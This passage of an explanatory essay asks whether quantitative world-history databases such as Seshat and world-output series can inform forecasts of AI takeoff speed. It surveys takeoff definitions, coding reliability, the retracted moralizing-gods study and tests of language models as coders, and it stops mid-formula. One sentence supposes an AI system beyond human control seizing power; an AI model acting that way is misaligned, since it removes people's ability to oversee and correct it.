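# What quantitative world-history databases can and cannot tell us about AI takeoff speed

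## Takeoff speed and the databases of world history

Takeoff speed is how quickly the world moves from artificial intelligence (AI) with modest effects to AI that transforms output, research and institutions. Researchers' estimates range from days to many decades. Nobody has observed a complete transition of this kind, so some researchers look for precedents, mainly the spread of farming and the industrial revolution. Several research projects have quantified thousands of years of history by estimating world population and production, coding how past states governed and kept records, and scoring how much energy people had available. Some writers infer from these data that history keeps accelerating through abrupt transitions, and that another may be due once machines can do most mental work. That inference depends on the quality of the data, which scholars mostly compiled to answer other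 questions.

### What counts as a fast takeoff

Older discussions measured takeoff speed in calendar time. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how long the step from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence would take. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives the ranges as decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. These ranges are hard to apply because nobody agrees on what would qualify as human-level intelligence or superintelligence. Ajeya Cotra, in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, prefers to measure takeoff speed by AI's effects on the world outside the computer. One of Cotra's measures is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries and materials would make in each calendar year.

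Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued for a slow takeoff, which he defined as one in which world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one. The takeoff is fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. Even a slow takeoff would be rapid by recent standards, since output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year, some six times the recent rate. Christiano expects a slow takeoff because people usually work out how to build a slightly worse machine before a better one, and a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would already change the world a great deal.

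This test can also be applied to estimates of past output. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looked for any time when the world economy doubled in n years without having first doubled in 4n years or fewer. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the thousand years from 4000 to 3000 BCE, though it had never before doubled in as few as four thousand. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. The estimates for such early periods are thin. All growth since then counts as slow under this test, including the industrial revolution, which is sometimes offered as the model of a sudden break.

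Steady technical progress, on the other hand, can fail the test. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes an economy in which AI substitutes perfectly for people and AI output triples every year. If human output stays fixed at one unit, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output grows from one unit to three, raising the total from two to four. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was 1/81 of a unit, so the total rose from 1.01 to 2 over those four years, just short of a doubling. By Christiano's rule this is a fast takeoff, although AI output never departed from its trend.

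Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, which models how investment and automation might drive AI progress, distinguishes the speed of the technology from the speed of its effects. Capabilities takeoff is how quickly AI systems improve as they approach and pass human intelligence. Davidson's main measure of it is the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earned from them in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms could profitably make the necessary changes within a year, whether or not they do. Impact takeoff is how quickly AI's effect on the world grows. Davidson measures it using economic output, either by the years between 5 percent and 20 percent annual growth or by the ratio of one doubling time to the next.

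AI's impact could be slower or more sudden than the improvement in its capabilities. Regulation, safety worries or a shortage of physical equipment could keep capable systems out of the economy for decades. Rules could also hold AI's economic effect near zero until a system beyond human control seized power, which would make the impact more sudden than the improvement.

Much of the current disagreement is about this gap. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI risk expect human-level AI soon but a transformed world only much later. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) describes a survey in which economists expect strong AI progress but no major departure from economic trends, partly because steam power, electricity and computers all took a long time to have their full effect. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and the spread of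 those products through society, and they reject fast-takeoff scenarios in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percent.

Historical databases can inform only the impact side of takeoff speed. They record populations, governments, cities and output, which reflect what people did with their techniques. They contain nothing comparable to a test score for an AI system that nobody has used yet.

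### Rates, doublings and jumps

A growth rate is the change over a period as a share of the starting amount. If a village harvests 100 tonnes of grain one year and 102 the next, the harvest's growth rate is 2 percent a year. The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. For a yearly growth rate g, it is ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, or about 35 years at 2 percent.

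Growth is exponential when the percentage rate stays fixed. At a steady 2 percent a year, the village harvests 200 tonnes after 35 years, 400 after 70 and 800 after 105. The increments get larger, but each doubling takes the same time. In everyday speech "exponential" often means "faster and faster", which is misleading here because the percentage rate doesn't rise.

Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with the size of the quantity. Suppose a village's harvest grows at a rate proportional to its size, so that it grows 1 percent a year at 100 tonnes, 2 percent at 200 and 4 percent at 400. Exponential growth follows dY/dt = rY with r constant, while this harvest follows dY/dt = aY², so its percentage rate, aY, rises with Y. Starting from 100 tonnes, the first doubling takes 50 years, the next 25 and the next 12.5. These doubling times add up to 100 years, and at year 100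 the formula gives an infinite harvest. No real quantity can become infinite, so a hyperbolic curve must stop being accurate before the year in which it reaches infinity.

A step change is a shift from one roughly constant growth rate to a higher one, with no steady acceleration beforehand. For example, a harvest that grows by 0.1 percent a year for a thousand years doubles about every 690 years. If new methods then raise the rate to 1 percent within a generation and it stays there, the harvest doubles about every 70 years.

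Sparse data can make these last two patterns almost impossible to distinguish. If the only estimates from the hyperbolic village are 100 tonnes in year 0, 200 in year 50 and 400 in year 75, a step change in year 50 from 1.4 percent annual growth to 2.8 percent fits them equally well. A fourth estimate, for year 25, would distinguish the two patterns only if it were accurate to within a few percent, because the harvest that year would be 133 tonnes under hyperbolic growth and 141 under the step change. By comparison, experts on Egypt's Old Kingdom disagree about whether Memphis, its largest settlement, housed 30,000 people or 50,000.

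### The sources and their time steps

That disagreement comes from Seshat, the Global History Databank, a project founded in 2011. Seshat codes polities, which are independent political units ranging from self-governing villages to empires. Because polities rise and vanish, the project builds its time series from a fixed set of regions, called Natural Geographic Areas. It lists the polities that held each region at successive century marks, and codes population, government, writing and much else for the whole of each polity (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues 2020, *The Equinox2020 Seshat Data Release*). Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*, used 414 polities from 30 of these regions. Seshat's live database now has social complexity variables for 619 polities.

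A region's series thus runs through a succession of different states. *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change*, a 2026 analysis of Seshat data, follows regions in this way and averages the values where several polities share a region at one date. This affects measurements of speed, because a conquest can appear as a sudden jump in a region's values. In 600 BCE the polity in Upper Egypt was the Egyptian kingdom of the Saite period, and by 500 BCE it was the Achaemenid Empire of Persia. The territory in the series jumps between the two dates because Persia had conquered Egypt.

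Ian Morris, a historian at Stanford, wanted to know why the West came to dominate the world. His *Social Development* (Morris 2010) scores only two places at each date, the most developed core of the West and that of the East, on energy capture, organization, war-making capacity and information technology. The cores move over time, with the Western one starting in the hill country of south-west Asia and ending in the United States. Morris also samples more often as the evidence improves and change speeds up, so the interval between scores shrinks from a thousand years to a hundred.

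The series for world population and output cover the whole world, so researchers don't have to choose regions. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) studied gross world product, the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The first figure, $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, an estimate of bare subsistence. Most people lived barely above subsistence until 1800, so for most of its length the output series is largely a population series converted into dollars. Population series go back further, and the one the economist Michael Kremer used in 1993 covers a million years.

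Anthropologists had their own samples well before this, notably George Murdock's *Ethnographic Atlas* (1967) and the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, which Murdock and Douglas White published in 1969. These mostly describe each society at one date.

| Source | Unit | Period | Time step | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seshat, from Turchin and colleagues | Polity, within a fixed region | From roughly 10,000 BCE; much later in some regions | 100 years | About 1900 CE |
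| Social development index, from Morris | Leading core region of East and of West | From 14,000 BCE | 1,000 years until 4000 BCE, then 500, then 250; 100 from 1400 BCE | 2000 CE |
| World population and output, from Roodman | The whole world | From 10,000 BCE | Uneven: 5,000 years at the start, nine at the end | 2019 CE |
| *Ethnographic Atlas* | Society | Mostly one date per society | None | Differs by society |
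| Standard Cross-Cultural Sample | Society, through one community at a set date | Mostly one date per society | None | Differs by society |

The ethnographic samples can't show how fast societies changed, because they describe each society at a single moment. Researchers can use them to compare a farming village with a kingdom, but not to find how long a village took to become a kingdom. Morris rejected the older anthropological indices for the same reason.

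Seshat's end date is a more awkward limit, because it excludes the whole age of computers. Its companion map dataset, Cliopatria, which Bennett, Mutch and colleagues assembled, continues to 2024. But it records the borders and durations of more than 1,600 political entities, and borders are a poor guide to the pace of technical change.

### Three claims and the data they need

The argument from world history that the AI transition will be abrupt combines three claims: change has accelerated, it came in abrupt transitions, and better information processing triggered those transitions. These claims are independent, since history could have accelerated smoothly, or in jumps that had nothing to do with writing or printing.

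A dataset can show acceleration only if it measures the same quantity at three or more dates, since two dates give only one growth rate. Its scale must also allow for further increases. Seshat codes many features as present or absent, so once a polity has written records, that variable cannot rise any further, however much more its people write. Uneven time steps can also distort growth rates. If a society doubles in one century and then stands still for nine, its fastest growth is 0.7 percent a year when measured every hundred years, but 0.07 percent when measured once in a thousand years. Morris's index and Roodman's series both sample recent times more closely than remote ones, so the sampling may explain part of the apparent calm of the early millennia. Long-run averages are still reliable despite this problem, and they do rise, but comparisons between the fastest bursts of different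 eras are not reliable.

Measuring abruptness requires more detailed data, with a time step shorter than the transition, several estimates on either side of it, and dating errors smaller than the gaps between those estimates. A change that took ten years and one that took ninety can look the same in a series with one value per century. Christiano's test depends on the difference between four years and one, and none of these sources has that resolution for any period before the modern one. They can, however, provide ratios between successive doubling times. Davidson computed these from Roodman's series, classifying a doubling as fast if the doubling time fell by a factor of at least four from the previous one, and slow if it fell by a factor of two or less. The four doublings between 1100 and 1913 gave ratios between 2 and 3, and the five since 1913 all gave ratios below 2. No historical series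 can test the further assumption that ratios over centuries carry over to ratios over years.

The claim about information processing is causal, so testing it requires the most from a database. Information must be a separate variable from size and wealth, as it is in Seshat and Morris's index but not in the series for world output. The improvement in information must also come before the growth it supposedly caused, and the time step must be fine enough to show this. If writing and a large state both appear between one century mark and the next, the data cannot show which came first. There must also be many separate cases, including societies that gained writing and did not go on to grow, because a sample of successes cannot show that writing caused the growth. The world as a whole provides one case and Morris two. Seshat's regions provide more, but fewer than their number suggests, because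 a borrowed script is weak evidence about what happens when a society develops its own. Turchin and colleagues point out that small societies may adopt writing or money from larger neighbours because it helps in dealing with them.

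## How past societies are turned into coded data

Scholars interpret artefacts and texts, and a Seshat coder reads their work and decides what to record as a number or a category such as "present". One entry for the Late Shang dynasty, which ruled in northern China until about 1046 BCE, shows how much depends on the scholars and the coder. Shang diviners carved questions to gods and ancestors into bone. Many of the inscriptions survive, but scholars still dispute whether they point to a high god who cared how people behaved. Seshat's coder cited one specialist, Robert Eno, and recorded that the Shang had no such god, which became a 0 in the statistical analysis.

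Slingerland, Monroe and colleagues, in *Historians Respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)*, object that Eno holds a minority view. They belong to the Database of Religious History, a rival project in which specialists answer set questions about the societies they study. Two other entries on the Shang in that database, by David Keightley and Lothar von Falkenhausen, contradict Eno's. A coder using the same evidence from the bones would have entered 1 by following the majority, or about 0.66 by averaging the three opinions.

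Many variables require much less judgment from the coder. Canals show that a community irrigated its fields, and bronze spearheads show that it had bronze weapons, so two trained people who read the same excavation report will nearly always record the same thing. Population falls in between, because archaeologists can measure a settlement's area but have to assume how many people lived on each hectare. A belief about the gods leaves no direct trace unless somebody writes it down.

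### Research assistants and specialists

Research assistants do most of Seshat's coding. *Large Language Models’ Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. A board of scholars chooses the variables and the polities. Assistants then search the published scholarship, enter a code and write a paragraph to justify it. Specialists review the variables that the team plans to use in its articles, often over several rounds. They had reviewed 14,000 of the 36,000 values the team released with the paper. The team expects review to change fewer than 5 percent of codes.

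The justifications are a strength because they let an outsider trace a number back to its source. *A Macroscope for Global History* (François, Currie and Turchin, 2016) explains that each value consists of a machine-readable code, a short explanatory text and references. Specialists also vouch for facts too obvious for anyone to have published, such as the absence of gunpowder in the Neolithic.

Research assistants work to a timetable, and because they share the same training, they tend to agree with one another more than specialists do. But an assistant who is new to a field can't tell whether the first book they find is representative of it. Specialists can, but few of them volunteer, and volunteers fill in the parts that interest them. This leaves gaps in the data, as two databases of the world's languages show. In the World Atlas of Language Structures, which relied on specialists, the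 average language has values for 18 percent of the features, compared with 69 percent in Grambank, where trained assistants do the coding and specialists settle the doubtful cases.

### What agreement between coders can show

Researchers usually test a coding scheme by giving two people the same material and comparing their codes. When a feature is rare, the percentage of matches can be high by chance. Suppose a ritual occurs in 10 percent of societies, and two coders each mark 10 percent of societies at random. They will agree on about 82 percent of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the observed rate of agreement and c is the rate expected by chance. Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance-level agreement scores 0. In this example, coders who agreed on 91 percent of cases would have a kappa of only 0.5.

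*Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026) reports how well coders agreed on a task much like Seshat's. Two people read ethnographers' descriptions of rituals and noted whether the participants sang, danced, marched, prayed, chanted or otherwise moved in time with one another. They agreed on 89 percent of cases on average, but the average kappa was 0.57. It was 0.92 for singing and 0.25 for general movement. Coders agree more on features they can see on the page. In *A molecular clock for writing systems* (2026), two people who coded the structure of 40 scripts reached a kappa of 0.877. But one feature in that study, curved strokes, had 92.9 percent raw agreement and a kappa of −0.04, because nearly every script had the same value.

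A high kappa shows that coders apply the rules in the same way, but they can still be wrong, because two assistants who use the same encyclopaedia will copy the same error. If a second assistant had also read only Eno, the two would have agreed perfectly about the Shang. Checking whether a code is correct means going back to the evidence, or at least asking a specialist who did not help write the code.

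The Seshat team does not appear to have published a kappa or any similar measure of agreement between coders. According to Slingerland and colleagues, a single assistant usually coded each value from a single source, so there was no second coding to compare. The team did record disagreement between experts in 506 cases, 1.1 percent of the data in one major study, but the critics attribute this low figure to how rarely anyone consulted a second expert. In the nearest thing to an outside test, the critics compared Seshat's codes for the religion and ritual variables of 12 polities in the middle Yellow River valley with codes that specialists had written or checked for the critics' own database, and fewer than a third matched.

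That result covers some of the hardest variables to code, in one region, and the people who computed it run a competing database. A mismatch also doesn't show which side is wrong. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the expectation that review will change fewer than 5 percent of codes. The variables differ, which explains some of the gap, and the method of checking may explain more. A reviewer who sees a code next to the argument for it may well accept it, while a specialist who starts from a blank form has to choose a code without that prompt.

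### Ranges, unknowns and the twenty copies

Seshat's coders can express doubt by entering a range instead of a single number or by recording rival opinions. They can also date a change within a polity's lifetime, for example a population of 12 million from 100 to 150 CE and 14 million from then until 220. Where the evidence for a feature is indirect, they can choose "inferred present" or "inferred absent", and where there is no evidence, they can choose "unknown". François and colleagues regard a well-founded "unknown" as information. The team also uses several indicators for each quality it cannot observe directly, so that evidence for one may survive where evidence for another is missing.

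Most statistical methods, however, need one value in every cell. For their 2018 analysis of 414 observations, Turchin and colleagues therefore made 20 copies of the dataset. Shin and colleagues describe the procedure in the supplementary information for *Scale and Information-Processing Thresholds in Holocene Social Evolution*. In each copy, every uncertain value is replaced with one draw from a distribution of possible values. If experts put the population of Memphis between 30,000 and 50,000, one copy might contain 34,000 and another 47,000. The researchers fill in missing values with estimates based on the known ones, a method called imputation. They then calculate nine summary measures for each copy, including population, government and information systems, and run the analysis on all 20. If a result barely changes from copy to copy, it is robust to the uncertainty that the coders recorded.

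The 20 copies produce 8,280 rows but still only 414 observations. On a scatterplot, each polity's copies form a short streak whose length reflects how uncertain the polity's values are. Shin and colleagues found these streaks small compared with the distances between polities, and concluded that the measured uncertainty affected neither their own results nor those of Turchin and colleagues.

If a coder enters a wrong value with confidence, all 20 copies will contain it. The copies also understate any doubt about what kind of money a polity used, because the team sampled population figures from ranges but assigned no uncertainty to its measure of money. Imputation also assumes that societies with gaps in their records resemble those without, and the gaps are most common for early polities. If early societies differed from later ones in ways that the known variables don't capture, every copy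 will be wrong in the same direction, and the close agreement between copies will be misleading.

### The moralizing gods dispute

In *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (*Nature*, 2019), Whitehouse, François and colleagues used Seshat to test the idea that fear of gods who punish wrongdoing helped societies grow large. They concluded that such gods appeared only after societies had passed about a million people. In 12 regions with data from both before and after the first record of a moralizing god, social complexity rose faster in the seven centuries before that record than in the seven centuries after it.

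Historians at the Database of Religious History criticized Seshat's codes. According to the paper, experts were involved throughout the religious coding, but when it was published, Seshat's public files named no expert reviewer for 63 percent of the polities. The team replied that the files were out of date and added more names. Vesna Wallace, whom the files credited with checking 49 polities, told the critics that she had taken no part in coding or vetting. She later co-wrote *Big Gods and big science*, one of the team's replies to commentators on later work by Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues.

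The historians also found that coders had copied values from one polity to the next. For the middle Yellow River valley, 110 values on religion and ritual came from only 16 independent observations. Coders used a specialist's remark about how often the Shang held certain rituals to code every later polity up to the Ming, almost three thousand years later. Copying is reasonable for some variables, since a state that inherits a literate bureaucracy probably keeps writing, but court ritual can change with a dynasty. Copying also distorts the apparent pace of change. A society looks static while coders repeat the old value, and when someone consults a new source, centuries of gradual change may show up as a single jump.

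Whitehouse, Turchin and colleagues (2020) replied in *A New Era in the Study of Global History Is Born* that the critics had misunderstood or misrepresented Seshat's methods, and that nothing in the critique cast doubt on the main findings.

By then, however, critics had already found a problem that did affect the conclusions, in an analysis first posted in May 2019. Four of them had also co-written the historians' critique. In *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021) examined the original paper's code. For 490 of that paper's 801 observations, or 61 percent, Seshat's coders had entered "unknown" or "suspected unknown" for moralizing gods. The original analysis changed all of these to known absences, and the paper did not mention it. In the whole database, coders had recorded only one known absence before a region's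 first moralizing god. It came from the middle Yellow River valley and seems to be the disputed Shang code.

Most of the unknowns were in small societies, because the paper's definition of moralizing gods required written evidence and small societies rarely had writing. Treating the unknowns as absences therefore made moralizing gods look like a product of large states, whatever people had believed. For example, comparisons with other Polynesian peoples suggest that Hawaiians believed in spirits who punished wrongdoing well before Europeans came, but Seshat's first record of such beliefs in Hawaii dates from the arrival of Europeans who could write them down.

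Beheim and colleagues reran the analysis three ways: leaving the unknowns out, filling them in from known observations, and treating presence and absence as equally likely. In all three, moralizing gods became probable at much lower levels of complexity. Their model put the likely emergence of these beliefs 600 to 1,400 years before the first record. They also reversed the result of the before-and-after comparison by moving each first appearance back one century, the smallest step in the data. Moralizing gods then came before the main rise in complexity.

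Conquest made matters worse, because a conquered region takes on its conqueror's values in the data. In three of the regions, population jumped from a few thousand to between 18 and 22 million within a century. *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods*, a reply by one of the paper's authors, argues that the reanalysis mishandled such cases, where moralizing gods arrived from societies that were already complex. This is a reasonable objection to moving every date back, since a god who came with an empire cannot have come a century before it. But Beheim and colleagues also ran the test without the regions where conquerors or missionaries had brought the gods. In the remaining six, the rate at which complexity rose did not clearly differ before and after the gods appeared, and moving the dates back by 300 years again put the gods first.

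The authors retracted the paper in 2021. In the retraction notice, reproduced by Retraction Watch (2021), they accepted that they should have entered "absent" or "inferred absent" in parts of the dataset instead of converting unknowns to zeros during the analysis. They maintained that their revised work still strongly supported the original conclusions. Beheim told Retraction Watch that the main objection had been to the lack of openness about missing data, more than to the conclusion.

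The team's corrected analysis, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (2023), uses an expanded database and reports no significant change in the main findings. In *Big Gods and big science*, the team attributes both complexity and moralizing religion mainly to intense warfare and productive farming, and finds no direct causal link between the two. These results depend partly on when "inferred absent" is justified. Earlier researchers had inferred that a society lacked moralizing gods only if someone had described its religion in detail without mentioning any. For a society that left no texts and met no literate observer, coding "inferred absent" is almost the same as the earlier practice of recording missing data as zero. The critics showed that the 2019 data could not establish whether complex societies or moralizing gods came first, but they did not prove that moralizing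 gods made societies grow.

The error discredits codes for religious belief in societies without writing, and the historians' findings cast doubt on the religion and ritual codes more widely. The error does not discredit Seshat's figures for population, territory, roads or government offices, which rely more on physical remains and administrative records. Specialists have also reviewed the data on social complexity and warfare more than most of the database. The nine summary measures do not include codes for belief, although one counts levels of religious hierarchy.

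Parts of the dispute nonetheless apply to the complexity data. According to the 2019 paper, assistants gathered the complexity variables with less supervision than the religious ones. Slingerland and colleagues add that the main text of the 2018 complexity paper says every code was reviewed, while its supplement says codes would be reviewed only "when possible" or "when necessary". The jumps that conquest produces also appear in population and territory. Evidence of writing can also disappear. In the Kachi Plain, in what is now Pakistan, Seshat records writing in 2500 BCE, none under the next two polities, and writing again by 300 BCE. Anyone who uses such codes to study information processing has to decide whether people there stopped writing or their texts have perished.

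### How little historians check this work

Outside specialists could catch many such errors, but few of them read this research. *Toward a New Universal History?* (Scheidel 2026), a review of a recent book by Turchin, checks the 20 most recent citations of several of Turchin's works. For a 2003 book, the only citing work by a historian was a paper on Byzantine history. For a 2009 book, none of the citing works was conventional history. The 2018 complexity paper did slightly better, with three archaeology papers and a history dissertation. Scheidel, a historian of the premodern world, had also commissioned a survey article for an ancient history journal to connect this research with historians. It had gathered 16 citations, nine of them from its own authors, Turchin's circle or the journal that published Scheidel's review.

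These are small samples, and citations reflect interest in the conclusions more than scrutiny of the codes. Several historians also work with Seshat and co-author its papers, but independent checking has been rare. It did happen in the dispute over moralizing gods, where much of it came from people with a rival database and theory. Few scholars have as strong a reason to check other codes, such as how many levels of officials a medieval kingdom had.

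Scheidel blames both historians, many of whom doubt that societies can be usefully compared in numbers, and quantitative researchers, who make little effort to reach them. He hopes that AI will support larger projects and make the methods easier to use for historians without statistical training.

### Language models as coders

In *Persuasively Wrong*, an essay on the difficulties of using language models in research, Zsambok (2026) calls data collection a major bottleneck for the Seshat team, since assistants need years to work through scattered and incomplete reports. Collaborators at the University of Hong Kong hired more than 100 assistants to build a database from Chinese excavation reports, which is more than Seshat can afford. Language models could help, but while an assistant who finds nothing can enter "unknown", a model may write a fluent justification for a wrong code, and a busy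 reviewer may accept it.

In the first large test, in 2024, Hauser and colleagues turned Seshat's codes into about 36,000 multiple-choice questions. Each asked whether a feature was present, inferred present, inferred absent or absent in a named polity at a given time. They tested seven language models and measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rate over the four answers so that a model can't score well by always choosing the most common one. Guessing would score 25 percent. The best model, GPT-4-Turbo, scored 46 percent and the weakest 33.6 percent. The models did better on earlier periods, and the more advanced ones did worst on Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa.

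This has two weaknesses as a test of coding ability. The models answered from memory, while a human coder reads sources. And the answer key consists of Seshat's own codes, most of which no specialist had reviewed, so some answers marked wrong may reflect errors in Seshat. The scores are also out of date, because much stronger models have replaced all seven. Newer results on the same questions are hard to find. The page for Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* still lists only seven models, and *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a June survey, found no systematic comparison of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, with other models on historical tasks. *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (2026) compares five history tests and finds that performance drops sharply when the questions are new to the models, cover the whole world or require a written answer. Seshat's codes are public,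 so a future model could score well on them because it saw them in training.

Goodall and colleagues came closer to the real job by having seven models read 567 passages about 73 cultures and look for 121 features of rituals. For the 115 features in the main test, the researchers scored each model with F1, which combines precision (P, the share of reported features that are really there) and recall (R, the share of real features that the model reports) as 2PR / (P + R). A perfect score is 1. The models scored between 0.12 and 0.41, and did worse on longer passages. The best models scored above 0.60 on plain facts, such as whether a ritual was a funeral or involved dancing, but below 0.30 on features that required judgment, such as psychological discomfort.

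The models did poorly on features that the two human coders disagreed about, and also on some easy ones. For singing in unison, where the people almost always agreed, the best model scored 0.75. While people tended to overlook features, models tended to report ones that were absent, a bias that would make institutions in a historical database seem to appear earlier than they did. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because a single expert supplied the correct answers for nearly all of the 115 features, and nobody knows how often a second expert would have agreed. The models also date from 2025 or before, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best current systems can do.

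Models do much better with features that need little interpretation. For *A molecular clock for writing systems*, Anthropic's model Claude coded 50 structural features of scripts, and its codes matched those of the human coders with a kappa of 0.929. But the study used the codes to measure how fast scripts change, and Claude's training texts also give the scripts' dates, so information about a script's age could have influenced its coding. To guard against this, the study defined the features without reference to dates and withheld dates from the human coders, whose codes still matched Claude's. Anyone who used a model to code Seshat's variables would face the same risk, since the model would have been trained on the standard accounts of which societies were advanced and when.

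People are still needed even when several models are run and their answers compared. In Goodall's study, the models agreed with one another less (average kappa 0.23) than the two humans did. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a software research study in which models agreed more with each other than with a human reviewer, and warns that two models can make the same mistake. It adds that a reviewer who reads a model's label and reasoning may lean towards that label.

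*How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) offers a way to use imperfect models safely. Researchers code a sample by hand, measure how the model's codes differ from their own, and correct the full set of results for the difference. The method works best on huge collections of similar records, such as thousands of short biographies. Seshat has only a few hundred polities and hundreds of different variables, so specialists would still have to code a large part of the data by hand.

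## Which societies and centuries the data leave out

Turchin and colleagues reported in 2018 that in many of the areas Seshat covers, social complexity stayed flat or rose slowly for centuries and then jumped. They noted that this fits a model in which societies change in bursts. Even if the coding is perfect, the pattern could also come partly from which places and centuries the database leaves out. Some of these gaps make history look more abrupt than it was, and others smoother.

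### Ten regions, three areas in each

The Seshat team divided the world into ten large regions and chose three areas in each, one where centralized societies appeared early, one where they appeared late, and one in between. In Europe, according to Turchin and colleagues' 2020 data release, the early area is Latium, around Rome, the intermediate one is the Paris Basin, and the late one is Iceland. "Early" is relative to the region. Southwest Asia's early area is Susiana, in what is now south-western Iran, while the Pacific's is the Big Island of Hawai‘i, which has a much shorter history of large societies.

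This design brings in villages and small chiefdoms from every part of the world, whereas coding the best-known societies would have produced a database largely of famous empires. It also spaces the areas far enough apart to limit duplication. But the sample isn't random. A third of the areas are late ones, regardless of what share of humanity lived in them, so the proportion of complex societies in the sample at a given date means little. The late areas also have short records, which often begin only when European explorers arrived. Iceland provides four observations, for 1000, 1100, 1200 and 1300 CE, and the first three describe the same commonwealth.

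An average across the areas will look smoother than the history of any one of them. If three areas each jump from 2 to 8 on a ten-point scale within a century, but do so a thousand years apart, their average rises from 2 to 4 to 6 to 8 over two thousand years.

The hundred-year time step has a similar effect, because the team left out any polity that began and ended between two century marks. The published list for Upper Egypt goes from a line of kings that ended in 343 BCE to the Ptolemaic kingdom, which began in 305 BCE, omitting the brief return of Persian rule and Alexander the Great's conquest. Turchin and colleagues acknowledge that some collapses are also missing from the data because a large neighbour took over the area before the next observation. Where many villages or chiefdoms shared an area, coders described one typical case, so the data don't show the rapid growth of any single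 village.

### The missing cities of Mexico and Mesopotamia

The design allowed only one early area per region, so it left out any second early centre. Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, point out that the sample omitted the Maya, Teotihuacan and the Aztecs. Six areas represented the Americas: the Finger Lakes, Cahokia and the Valley of Oaxaca in the north, and Cuzco, northern Colombia and the lowland Andes in the south. Only Oaxaca is in Mesoamerica, one of the few parts of the world where people invented writing independently. Because the sample omitted the Maya, who had the most fully developed script in the Americas, it is a weak basis for claims about how American societies fared without writing.

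The original sample also had no area in southern Mesopotamia, where the Sumerians built some of the first cities and developed cuneiform. A Mesopotamian state could enter the data only if it ruled a sampled area, such as neighbouring Susiana.

The project has since filled some of these gaps. Seshat's *Beyond the World Sample 30* lists five additional areas: southern Mesopotamia, Galilee, Crete, the middle Ganges and the Basin of Mexico. The Basin of Mexico adds Teotihuacan and the Aztecs, but none of the five is in the Maya lowlands. The 2018 study of complexity and the 2020 study by Shin and colleagues used the original 30 areas. *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) used all 35. According to Scheidel, Turchin's 2025 book analyses 536 polities.

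Leaving out the Basin of Mexico removed at least one abrupt case and made the sample look smoother. Teotihuacan rose to prominence after about 100 BCE, and Seshat puts its population at 60,000 to 80,000 by 150 CE, which made it the largest city in the Americas. But coding such a case does not guarantee that its speed can be measured. Seshat dates the Aztec Empire's control of the basin to 1427–1519. Only one century mark falls in that period, so the data contain a single observation of the empire, in 1500, which cannot show how fast it grew.

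These gaps affect most of the quantitative literature. A 2026 survey, *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, found eight quantitative studies of how social complexity evolved, and six of them used Seshat. Agreement among those six may partly reflect the biases of one sample.

### Galton's problem

In the 1880s the statistician Francis Galton argued that comparisons of cultures should not count tribes as separate evidence if they had taken a custom from the same source, because they were "duplicate copies of the same original." *Neighbours and relatives* (Bromham and Yaxley, 2023) gives a modern example. Countries with more IKEA stores have won more Nobel prizes, because both are concentrated in northern Europe. Each Scandinavian country seems to confirm the link, but they share a history and a location, so together they add little more evidence than one of them would.

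Many polities appear in Seshat more than once. The same polity can supply observations at successive century marks, and an empire such as Rome appears in several areas at once. The 2018 study describes its data as 414 societies, but Shin and colleagues count 285 distinct polities among the 414 observations. A later version of the dataset had more than twice as many observations (864) but only six more polities (291).

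A standard formula for clustered samples shows roughly how much this matters. If n observations come in groups of m, and observations within a group have a correlation of ρ, they estimate an average about as precisely as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent observations would. Seshat's 414 observations come from 30 areas, or about 14 per area. They would be equivalent to about 56 independent observations if the correlation within areas were 0.5, and about 37 if it were 0.8. These correlations are illustrative, and the calculation ignores borrowing between areas, which would lower the numbers further.

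Borrowing institutions makes a society's history look more abrupt. Between 400 and 600 CE, the Kansai region of Japan acquired Buddhism, a national treasury, a formal law code, and a script and fiscal policies modelled on China's. This appears in the data as a leap, but the Chinese had taken much longer to develop those institutions. The leap therefore shows how quickly a society can adopt a working system, not how quickly people can invent one. Neighbours that borrow from the same source will also leap at about the same time, which can look like a general law of history.

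Researchers can correct for some of this. The 2022 study predicts a society's complexity one century ahead and allows for both spread between neighbours and common descent. In simplified form, its model is:

Y(t+1) = a + bY(t) + cX(t) + dN(t) + eR(t) + error

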